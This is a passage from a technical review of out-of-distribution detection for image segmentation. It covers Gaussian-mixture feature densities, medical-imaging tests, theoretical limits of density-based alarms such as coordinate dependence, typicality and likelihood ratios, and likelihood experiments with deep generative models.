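Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, fitted Gaussian mixtures to a DeepLabv3+ network that others had already trained on Cityscapes:

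1. They ran the network on training images and took 256 features per pixel from the last layer before the class scores.
2. They grouped the pixels by the class that the network predicted, keeping at most 500 per class and image to limit correlation.
3. They fitted two Gaussians per class, using a shuffled set of 100,000 feature vectors.
4. They scored new pixels by the marginal density, weighting each class by how often the network predicts it.

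Grouping by prediction makes human labels unnecessary for the density, but any training pixel that the network misclassifies ends up in the wrong mixture.

Postels and colleagues tested OOD detection on Fishyscapes, a benchmark of street scenes containing unexpected objects. Anomalous pixels are the positive class, so FPR95 measures false alarms on normal pixels. The benchmark also uses average precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over detection rates. In a separate test, Postels and colleagues measured how well each score found misclassified pixels in ordinary Cityscapes images.

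| Score | AUROC for misclassified pixels | Average precision for anomalies | Normal pixels flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.94 | 0.029 | 45% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | not reported | 0.098 | 38% |
| Marginal density | 0.70 | 0.031 | 24% |

The density raised the fewest false alarms at 95% detection, but it still flagged 24% of normal pixels, which is a lot when anomalies are rare. If 10,000 of an image's two million pixels are anomalous, this method catches 9,500 of them but also flags about 478,000 normal pixels, so only 2% of its flags are correct. Postels and colleagues observed that many ordinary parts of the images had densities as low as the foreign objects, but could not tell whether feature collapse or a poor fit caused this. They had also chosen the mixture settings on Fishyscapes validation images, which contain foreign objects. A developer facing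 an unknown shift would not have such examples for tuning.

At detecting misclassified pixels on Cityscapes, the density had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.94 for softmax entropy. On Pascal VOC, DDU's density did better than entropy at marking wrong pixels as uncertain, but that comparison used a different dataset and a measure that depends on a threshold. At a given threshold, a method can catch more wrong pixels simply by marking more pixels as uncertain. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the Cityscapes comparison is the stronger evidence on whether density ranks pixels by their risk of error.

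### GMMSeg: mixtures as the classifier

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *GMMSeg*, replaced the softmax layer with Gaussian mixtures, so the same densities classify pixels and raise the alarm. Each class has five Gaussians over 64 features. Their covariances are diagonal, which means that each Gaussian ignores correlations between features. Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities, with equal shares for all classes. Training alternates between two updates:

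1. One round of expectation-maximisation updates the mixtures. It uses pixels from the current images and from a memory of earlier ones, which takes 100 pixels per class from each image. A constraint divides the pixels of a class evenly among its five Gaussians, so that none goes unused.
2. A gradient step then adjusts the layers that compute the features, to make the class probabilities more accurate. It leaves the mixtures unchanged.

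Liang and colleagues also tried training the mixtures themselves for classification. On Cityscapes, this version had a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 81.0%, against 81.1% for the original. IoU is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, so the earlier example with a Dice score of 0.8 has an IoU of 72/108, or 0.67. On Fishyscapes, however, the AUROC was only 0.898, against 0.973 for the original, and at the threshold that detected 95% of anomalous pixels, this version also flagged 52% of normal pixels, against 13%. The two versions classified almost equally well but differed greatly at detecting anomalies, which fits the earlier point that class probabilities depend only on ratios between densities.

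Fitting the mixtures to an already trained softmax network gave a mean IoU of only 31.6% on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, compared with 46.0% for alternating training. This suggests that mixtures can be a poor fit for ordinary softmax features, although the experiment did not test how well the fitted densities detect OOD pixels.

For the OOD tests, Liang and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and evaluated on 100 validation images from Fishyscapes and 60 from Road Anomaly, which shows unusual objects on or near roads. The scores below come from DeepLabv3+ networks. The standardised class score is the network's highest raw class score, rescaled by the usual mean and spread for that class.

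| Score | Fishyscapes AUROC | Normal pixels flagged at 95% detection | Road Anomaly AUROC | Normal pixels flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.870 | 46% | 0.738 | 68% |
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian per class | 0.925 | 30% | 0.767 | 59% |
| Standardised class score | 0.969 | 15% | 0.820 | 50% |
| GMMSeg | 0.973 | 13% | 0.847 | 48% |

GMMSeg clearly beat the single Gaussian per class, but it also trained its features differently, so the comparison does not show how much the extra Gaussians helped. Liang and colleagues varied the number of Gaussians only in an accuracy test, where mean IoU rose from 44.2% with one to 46.0% with five and then levelled off. The standardised class score, which uses no feature density, came close to GMMSeg on these images. The gap was wider on the hidden Fishyscapes test set, where GMMSeg flagged 7% of normal pixels and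 the standardised score flagged 22%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) used laser scans of roads instead of photographs. They trained on 19 classes and treated other objects, such as rubbish bins and animals, as OOD. GMMSeg's density had an AUROC of 0.876. They then sampled the means and variances of the mixtures to get 20 plausible versions, and measured how much these disagreed about a pixel's class. This raised the AUROC to 0.911, but at the threshold that detected 95% of OOD pixels, it still flagged 40% of normal ones. Disagreement can also miss pixels far from all the data, which density would flag, because the 20 versions may well agree on the nearest class.

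All these OOD figures come from road scenes and concern semantic shift, whereas a change of scanner is usually covariate shift. Good results on road obstacles are therefore only indirect evidence of how well OOD detection would work on scans.

### One Gaussian for all pixels or one per class

Many medical studies, including work on the widely used segmentation network nnU-Net, fit one Gaussian to all features regardless of class. Cho, Park and Choo object in *Training Auxiliary Prototypical Classifiers for Explainable Anomaly Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) that this discards the class information in the features.

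A small example shows how fitting one Gaussian to all classes can fail. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed around 0 in background pixels and around 10 in organ pixels, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and 90% of pixels are background. One Gaussian fitted to all of them has mean 1 and variance 10. A pixel at 5, where there are almost no data, has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4²/10 = 1.6, while a typical organ pixel at 10 has a squared distance of 9²/10 = 8.1. A threshold that accepts 95% of pixels would therefore accept the pixel at 5 and reject half of the organ pixels. With one Gaussian per class, the pixel at 5 has a squared distance of 25 from both means, and the organ pixel at 10 has a distance of 0 from the organ mean.

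The argument applies to densities of individual pixels but fails for methods that first average the features over the image. If half of an image's pixels are organ and half are background, its averaged feature is about 5, which is normal for such an image. Separate Gaussians fitted to each class would wrongly flag it, but a single Gaussian fitted to the averages of many images could describe it well.

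Even for individual pixels, a single Gaussian may do better than the example suggests, because real features have many dimensions and a foreign input can deviate in directions where the classes hardly differ. This happened with Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier, where a single Gaussian did as well as one per class.

Class-wise models also have more parameters to estimate. With 256 features, a mean and a full covariance have 33,152 parameters. Nineteen classes with separate covariances need about 630,000, and those for rare classes must be estimated from few patients. The resulting model can flag ordinary differences between people as anomalies. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing one covariance among all classes or by using diagonal covariances. GMMSeg uses five diagonal Gaussians per class, with a total of 640 means and variances, but diagonal Gaussians can miss an input whose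 features are individually normal and unusual only in combination.

### Tests on medical images

There is little direct evidence from medical segmentation. *Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* (2025) describes any use of OOD detection in that field as uncommon. Of the three medical studies below, two used one Gaussian per class, and the other used a mixture without classes. None fitted a class-conditional mixture, with several Gaussians for each class, to a segmentation network.

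Cho and colleagues attached a small classifier to the encoder of a U-Net, a standard medical segmentation network. The encoder condenses the image into features. Each class, including background, has a mean and a diagonal covariance, which are learned during training rather than computed from the reference data. The score for each position in the feature map is its distance to the nearest class mean, and the image's score is the sum over all positions.

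The extra classifier also learns from artificial outliers, which Cho and colleagues made by rotating, flipping, shuffling or distorting training images. Training moves ID features towards their class means and outlier features away from those means. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains a classifier to separate ID features from synthetic OOD ones instead of fitting densities. In both cases, detection may depend on how closely the artificial outliers resemble the real shift.

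Cho and colleagues tested their method on heart and prostate MRI. The main competing method, FCDD, also learns from artificial outliers but measures distance from a single centre.

| Reference data | OOD data | Ensemble | FCDD | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, scanner vendor A | Heart, vendor B | 0.503 | 0.535 | 0.605 |
| Heart, vendor A | Heart, vendors C and D | 0.611 | 0.647 | 0.832 |
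| Heart, vendor B | Heart, vendor A | 0.915 | 0.882 | 0.972 |
| Prostate | Prostate, another dataset | 0.738 | 0.843 | 0.938 |
| Prostate | Heart, vendor A | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The figures are AUROCs for whole images. The class-wise score did best on all the near-OOD shifts, although its AUROC of 0.605 for vendor B is only a little better than chance. Averaged over the four OOD sets for each reference dataset, its advantage over FCDD was 0.04 to 0.08 with the U-Net but about 0.01 or less with DeepLabV3. The study did not compare one Gaussian per class with one Gaussian for all features, a comparison that would have tested the objection directly.

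The score maps also highlighted parts of some ID test images. A medical expert found that most of the flagged heart slices came from the apex and most of the flagged prostate slices from the base. These slices make up a small part of each scan, so they are rare in the training data even though they are in-distribution.

*OOD-SEG* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used pixel-level alarms for a different purpose, to identify background in surgical and dental images. Experts had marked parts of some organs and tissues in these images but no background. A network trained on these labels can only choose among the marked classes, so the method treated pixels with low scores as background. To test this, Wang and colleagues left some classes out of training and used them as OOD data. One score was based on the Mahalanobis distance, with class means and a shared covariance.

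| Images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig organs | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Mouth and teeth | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Human abdominal surgery | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

These AUROCs are stricter than usual, because a known pixel counts as accepted only if the network also assigns the right class. ODIN, which here only rescales the softmax output, did best on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest the covariance was hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Having many pixels helps little with this, because the pig images came from only 11 animals.

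Another possible reason is that they passed the negative distances through a softmax, which cancels any distance common to all the classes. In the earlier two-class example, the ordinary point (0, 0) and the unusual point (0, 2) would then get the same score. Wang and colleagues report that the softmax made no measurable difference to performance, which suggests that the common part of the distance carried little information about these held-out classes.

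In *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025) used a mixture of many Gaussians, but without class labels or a segmentation network to monitor. They looked for lesions and other abnormalities in brain MRI, liver CT and retinal scans. They took features from DINOv2, a network trained on ordinary photographs that gives each small patch of an image 384 numbers, and fitted the mixture to patches from normal images. A Dirichlet process mixture starts with more Gaussians than it needs and shrinks the weights of the unneeded ones towards zero. Of the original 500 Gaussians, 120 to 150 remained, and some matched anatomical structures, such as the fluid-filled ventricles of the brain.

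The Gaussian likelihood was usually not the best way to use this mixture. On brain MRI, the likelihood under the best-fitting Gaussian had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.929, against 0.951 for cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of a feature vector and the nearest mean. Rescaling all vectors to the same length raised these to 0.955 and 0.962. On liver CT, the rescaled likelihood scored slightly higher than cosine similarity, at 0.957 against 0.955. The fitted means therefore helped locate normal tissue, but the variances added little to detection and often made it worse.

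## What theory says a density can and cannot reveal

Some density alarms fail because of poor estimates, such as a covariance fitted to too few examples, which more data could fix. Three theoretical arguments concern limits that would remain even if developers knew the exact density of the reference population. They are based on the coordinates in which density is measured, the rarity of the densest inputs in high dimensions, and the unknown density of the OOD inputs.

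### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue from three premises:

1. Whether an object is anomalous depends on the object, not on the numbers used to describe it.
2. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, because anyone can undo it. With unlimited data, a good detector should therefore flag the same objects before and after the change.
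3. An invertible change of coordinates can reverse the order of two densities.

A detector that ranks inputs by density can therefore flag different objects before and after the change, even if it uses the exact density both times.

The third premise rests on the change-of-variables formula. If *u* = *f*(*x*) for an invertible function *f* of one variable, then

$$p_U(u)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

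The density falls where *f* spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. With several variables, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces *f*′(*x*).

For example, suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2*x*, and let *u* = *x*⁴. The derivative is 4*x*³, so the density of *u* is 2*x*/(4*x*³) = 1/(2*x*²).

| *x* | Density of *x* | *u* | Density of *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
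| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0016 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.656 | 0.62 |

The probabilities are the same in both coordinates, but the densities differ. An interval of width 0.01 around *x* = 0.2 has a probability of 0.004, so its density in *x* is 0.4. The same interval is only about 0.00032 wide in *u*, so its density there is about 12.5. An alarm that flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest density will flag values of *x* below 0.22 if it uses the density in *x*, and values above 0.97 if it uses the density in *u*. Both alarms use a perfect density and have the same false alarm rate, but they flag no input in common. If *u* were *x*² instead, the density would be 1 everywhere, and no input would look more unusual than any other.

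Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible map can change the densities of inputs almost arbitrarily. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, then for nearly any positive score there is an invertible map that makes each input's density after mapping equal to its score. The map only needs to stretch one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, a map can even exchange the densities of an ordinary input and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So training a network until its features are Gaussian does not guarantee that unusual inputs have low density.

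A linear change of coordinates scales the volume of every region by the same factor, so it preserves the ranking of inputs by density. It also leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. But neural network layers are nonlinear, and so are many brightness adjustments in cameras and image software. Two layers of one network can therefore rank the same inputs differently, even if the density estimate at each layer is accurate.

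Using raw pixel values affects which inputs a density estimate flags. In an example by Le Lan and Dinh, about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are spread over many near-black shades. White pixels stand out to the eye, but they have the same density as each near-black shade because the near-black pixels occupy a thousand times as much colour space. A density alarm therefore flags only the grey pixels. This is partly justified, since grey is rarer than white, but density does not measure how far white is from the other shades.

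One reply is to accept the argument and give up on detection without assumptions. Developers would instead choose a representation using what they know about which differences matter. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe reference data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breeds gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. That difference doesn't help detect other animals, whereas a model of species would treat dogs and cats alike. Le Lan and Dinh also want developers to state such knowledge openly, but warn that choosing relevant features is not enough, because a map can stretch those features too. A classifier's features reflect knowledge about its classes, but their scale was not trained for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

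Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that some inputs are impossible under the reference distribution. Such inputs have a true density of zero in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can rank them above ID inputs. The argument holds only if the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would give every image a positive density. The argument is also of little help to an alarm built from fitted Gaussians, because their density is positive everywhere and so doesn't show which inputs are impossible.

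### The densest inputs may almost never occur

A density alarm accepts the densest inputs most readily, but in high dimensions the population may almost never produce these inputs. For example, a Gaussian with 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the origin. A random draw's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squared features that average 1 each, so it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. The chance that it is below 500 is less than 10⁻⁴¹.

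This happens because there is so little space near the origin. At distance *r*, the density is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2), while the volume of a thin shell is proportional to *r*⁹⁹⁹. The shell's probability is proportional to their product, which peaks at *r*² = 999.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose to check whether inputs belong to the typical set. For a single input, this set contains every *x* that satisfies

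$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\varepsilon$$

The entropy *H* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the population, and ε is a tolerance. The original definition from information theory uses the average of −log *p* over a sequence of independent draws, and long sequences almost always satisfy it. A single input with many independent features behaves similarly.

For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the condition simplifies to requiring a squared distance from the origin within 2ε of 1,000. With ε = 44, the test accepts about 95% of draws and rejects the origin, where the density is highest. A typicality test is thus a two-sided density test, which flags inputs whose density is too high or too low.

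The usual Mahalanobis alarm is one-sided, flagging only inputs that are too far from the class mean. If a class has 512 Gaussian features, its members' squared distances to the mean average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An input exactly at the mean has a squared distance of 0, which is 16 standard deviations below average, yet it gets the most familiar score possible.

A whole OOD dataset can fall in such a region. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-density that a model *p*_θ assigns to inputs from a population *Q* into two parts:

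$$\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,p_\theta)-H(Q)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model describes *Q*, and is zero when they match. The entropy *H*(*Q*) is low when the inputs in *Q* vary little. If the OOD inputs vary much less than the ID inputs, their low entropy can outweigh the divergence and give them a higher average log-density than the ID inputs, even when the model describes the ID data perfectly.

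Suppose, for instance, that the OOD inputs also have 1,000 independent Gaussian features with mean 0, but with standard deviation 0.9 instead of 1. The divergence lowers their average log-density by 10 relative to ID inputs, while their lower entropy raises it by 105. Their squared distances from the mean are near 810, so nearly all of them have higher density than nearly all ID inputs. Flagging low-density inputs therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.0005, far worse than chance. The typicality test with ε = 44 flags more than 99% of the OOD inputs.

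Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer this as an explanation for why some image models give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density. The test by Nalisnick and colleagues detected several such datasets, though its success varied with the model.

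Typicality has its own weaknesses, because developers must choose which quantity to test, and that choice determines which points count as anomalies. Li and colleagues consider both the squared distance from the origin and the average of the features. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance is usually near 1,000, and the average is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The origin has an average of 0, so it is typical by that measure, even though its squared distance is far too small. A point with every feature equal to 1 has an ordinary squared distance, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations too high.

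The formal definition of the typical set does not remove the choice of which set to use. Zhang and colleagues consider long sequences of independent trials that each succeed with probability 75%. The typical set contains sequences with about 75% successes and leaves out the most probable sequence, in which every trial succeeds. With 100 trials, that sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 successes. Replacing one of the 75-success sequences with the all-success sequence gives a set of the same size with higher total probability, so small size and high probability do not single out the typical set. The definition also depends on density, which changes with the coordinates. If a change of coordinates makes the density uniform, every input passes the typicality test.

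Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the puzzling image results to errors in the models. They assume that the distribution of photographs could never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers zero density. A small error could reverse the ranking. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 possible OOD images. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the OOD images gives each of them a probability of 10⁻⁶, against 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ for each ID image. Every OOD image then has a higher probability than every ID image, yet the model's average log-likelihood on ID images is only 0.01 below the perfect value of −13.82, and only about one in a hundred of its samples would be an OOD image.

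This explanation is compatible with the one based on entropy, since both errors and low entropy can raise the likelihood of OOD images. How much each contributes depends on whether the distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption of no overlap untestable. It is plausible for house numbers and animals, but overlap is much harder to rule out for scans of the same organ from two similar scanners.

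### The best test is a ratio

Let π be the share of OOD inputs among all inputs that the classifier receives. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is OOD:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

The share π is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false alarm rate. The ratio is also the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. A density alarm uses only the ID density. Li and colleagues conclude that it measures how common an input is among ID data, not whether the input is more likely to have come from somewhere else.

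Suppose ID inputs are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0, and OOD inputs are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same ID density, 0.054, so a detector that uses only ID density gives them the same score. The ratio of OOD density to ID density is exp(2*x* − 2), which is 0.002 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. Ranking inputs by this ratio gives an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.855 for ranking by low ID density. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, ranking by the ratio leaves 36% of OOD inputs undetected, and ranking by density leaves 48%.

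A less accurate model of the ID data can even detect these OOD inputs better. Li and colleagues show that the AUROC in this example rises as the mean of the fitted Gaussian moves away from the OOD inputs, towards minus infinity. A Gaussian wrongly centred on −2 scores 0.921, because it gives almost every larger number a lower density. They report a similar conflict between fit and detection for densities of an image classifier's features. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this conflict with image models, taking one trained model as the true ID distribution and using celebrity photographs as OOD inputs. The exact density had an AUROC of 0.96, while a second model, trained only briefly on samples from the first, had 0.98.

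Developers rarely know the OOD density, and a ratio built on a wrong guess can do much worse than density alone. The table gives AUROCs for three possible shifts, with the ratio always built for OOD inputs around 2.

| Score | OOD around 2 | OOD around −2 | Half around each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ID density | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Ratio built for OOD around 2 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.500 |

If OOD inputs are equally likely to lie on either side, ranking inputs by the correct ratio gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest density, and the best possible AUROC is 0.855. Density alone is therefore a reasonable precaution when the direction of the shift is unknown.

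ID density alone is optimal for detecting OOD inputs when those inputs are uniformly distributed. The ratio of OOD density to ID density then has a constant numerator, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low ID density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) credits Bishop (1994) with using this assumption to justify a density threshold, and extends the result to AUROC. The OOD inputs need not be exactly uniform, as long as the ratio depends only on the ID density and rises as that density falls. If ID inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0, OOD inputs from a wider Gaussian with the same centre meet this condition. OOD inputs clustered around 2 do not, because −2 and 2 have equal ID densities but very different OOD densities.

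But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. In the earlier example with density 2*x*, 0.2 is more suspicious than 0.9 if OOD inputs are uniform in *x*, but less suspicious if they are uniform in *u* = *x*⁴. Choosing the coordinates for a density alarm therefore amounts to guessing where OOD inputs will fall. Järve and colleagues suggest that some representation may always exist in which OOD inputs are uniform. Le Lan and Dinh's method for making a distribution uniform would produce such a representation under the conditions they set, but using it requires already knowing the OOD distribution.

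Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) show in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ranking images by the exact ID density is equivalent to ranking them by the output of an ideal classifier trained to separate ID data from uniform noise. In pixel space, uniform noise looks like television static. They see little reason to expect that a classifier trained to tell photographs from static would recognise photographs of a new class as OOD.

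Ratio methods replace this implicit guess with an explicit one, called a background distribution. Researchers have built backgrounds from distorted ID images, from large collections of unrelated images, and from the file size that an image compressor achieves. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that averaging the logarithm of the ratio cancels the entropy of the incoming data, *H*(*Q*), because it appears once for each density. The relative Mahalanobis distance similarly uses a single Gaussian for all classes as its background. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives detection features from the assumed ID and OOD distributions, so different assumptions about the OOD data lead to different features.

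By the same reasoning, the best score for finding the classifier's mistakes is *p*(*x*|wrong)/*p*(*x*|correct), which compares the inputs the classifier gets wrong with those it gets right. Even a perfect OOD ratio is not the best score for this purpose. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, *p*(*x*|wrong)/*p*(*x*|correct) ranks the ambiguous midpoint (3, 0) as riskier than the outlying point (0, 2), if the class probabilities hold at both, whereas ranking by low density reverses the order.

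### What can be learned from ID data alone

Developers usually lack examples of the shift they will face. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines when an algorithm can learn out-of-distribution (OOD) detection from in-distribution (ID) data alone. It considers a collection of possible situations, each with an ID and an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable for the collection if one algorithm approaches the best achievable performance in every situation as the number of ID examples grows, at a rate that holds for all of them.

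The shifts to 2 and −2 show why this can be impossible. The ID data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot tailor its score to the shift. The best AUROC for either shift is 0.921, but no single score can reach it on both. A score's average AUROC over the two shifts equals its AUROC against an equal mixture of them, which cannot exceed 0.855. Fang and colleagues derive a general requirement for learnability from this. For a given ID distribution, the best AUROC against any mixture of two possible OOD distributions must equal the average of the best AUROCs against each, weighted as in the mixture. Overlap between ID and OOD data can violate this requirement, and they prove that detection is not learnable if every pair of ID and OOD distributions is possible.

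Zhang and colleagues similarly prove that for any fixed score that reduces an input to one number without identifying it uniquely, some OOD distribution exists on which the score does no better than chance. This holds even if the score uses the exact ID density. For example, suppose the ID data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Moving every point onto the diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin produces data that look completely different when plotted. But the density depends only on that distance, so a density alarm and a typicality test both have an AUROC of 0.5. The theorem doesn't show that a new scanner or hospital is likely to produce such a distribution.

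Detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD data do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of detectors with finite VC dimension, a measure of a family's flexibility. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also show that if the number of possible ID distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come close to the lowest possible error on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

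In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) considered a weaker standard of learnability, which lets the required number of examples depend on the unknown distributions instead of fixing it in advance for all of them. Without further assumptions, detection still fails even when in-distribution (ID) and OOD data never overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and the sample doesn't show whether a gap belongs to the ID data or the OOD data.

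Detection becomes learnable under the weaker standard if all OOD inputs lie more than a known distance τ from all possible ID inputs. The algorithm can then accept every input within τ of a known ID example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the examples fill the ID region. If that region also has a known maximum diameter, the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain the same two results without assuming a minimum distance, if the distributions don't overlap and either the ID or the OOD density is known to vary smoothly enough.

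They suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. But a gap in pixel space is not enough for an alarm that uses a classifier's features, because feature collapse can remove that gap.

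## Experiments with the likelihood of whole images

A density fitted to a classifier's features can miss an unusual input if the features discard what makes it unusual. An alternative is to model the whole image with a deep generative model, a network that learns to give its training images high likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models could support Bishop's proposal to flag inputs with low estimated density. Their models, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers from SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

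### The 2018 experiments

The experiments covered three kinds of model:

- Glow is a flow, an invertible network that turns an image *x* into an equally long list of numbers *z*. Training pushes *z* towards a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is log *p*(*z*) plus a volume term from the change-of-variables formula.
- PixelCNN is autoregressive. It predicts each colour value from the ones before it, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities.
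- A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. It gives only an approximate likelihood.

The results are in bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Here *D* is the number of colour values (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). The result is roughly how many bits an ideal compressor based on the model would need per colour value, compared with 8 in an uncompressed image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The table gives the averages for Glow. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

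| Training data | Training images | ID test images | OOD images | Image of one uniform shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per value between CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, a density ratio of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher, so a few outliers did not cause the gap.

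PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder showed the same reversal on both pairs of datasets. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, or on ImageNet also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to images from its own training distribution. The effect went only one way, since Glow trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not remove the reversal. Stopping training earlier would not have removed it either, because SVHN images had higher likelihoods throughout training.

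### Variance, simplicity and architecture

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. Suppose the training distribution *p*\* and the OOD distribution *q* have the same mean *x*₀. Approximating the model's log-density by a quadratic around that mean gives

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big]$$

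The second derivative ∇² log *p* is negative near a peak. If the OOD images also vary less than the training images, the right-hand side is positive and the OOD images get a higher average log-likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, and SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower in each colour channel, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it.

They derived this prediction for a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. In ordinary Glow, the volume term accounted for SVHN's higher likelihood, but SVHN also had the higher likelihood in the constant-volume version. As a further check, they reduced the variance of the images by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

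A later experiment shows that variance can't be the general explanation. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added faint noise to SVHN images, which raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027. CIFAR-10's variance was still much higher, at 0.06262, yet ordinary Glow now gave SVHN a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. The change in variance implies noise with a standard deviation below two of the 256 brightness levels, but even noise this faint makes pixels in smooth areas much harder to predict from their neighbours.

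This fits the explanation that Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues give in *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models* (2019), which is that an image's complexity influences its likelihood. In one of their experiments, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels. As the images became simpler, their likelihood rose.

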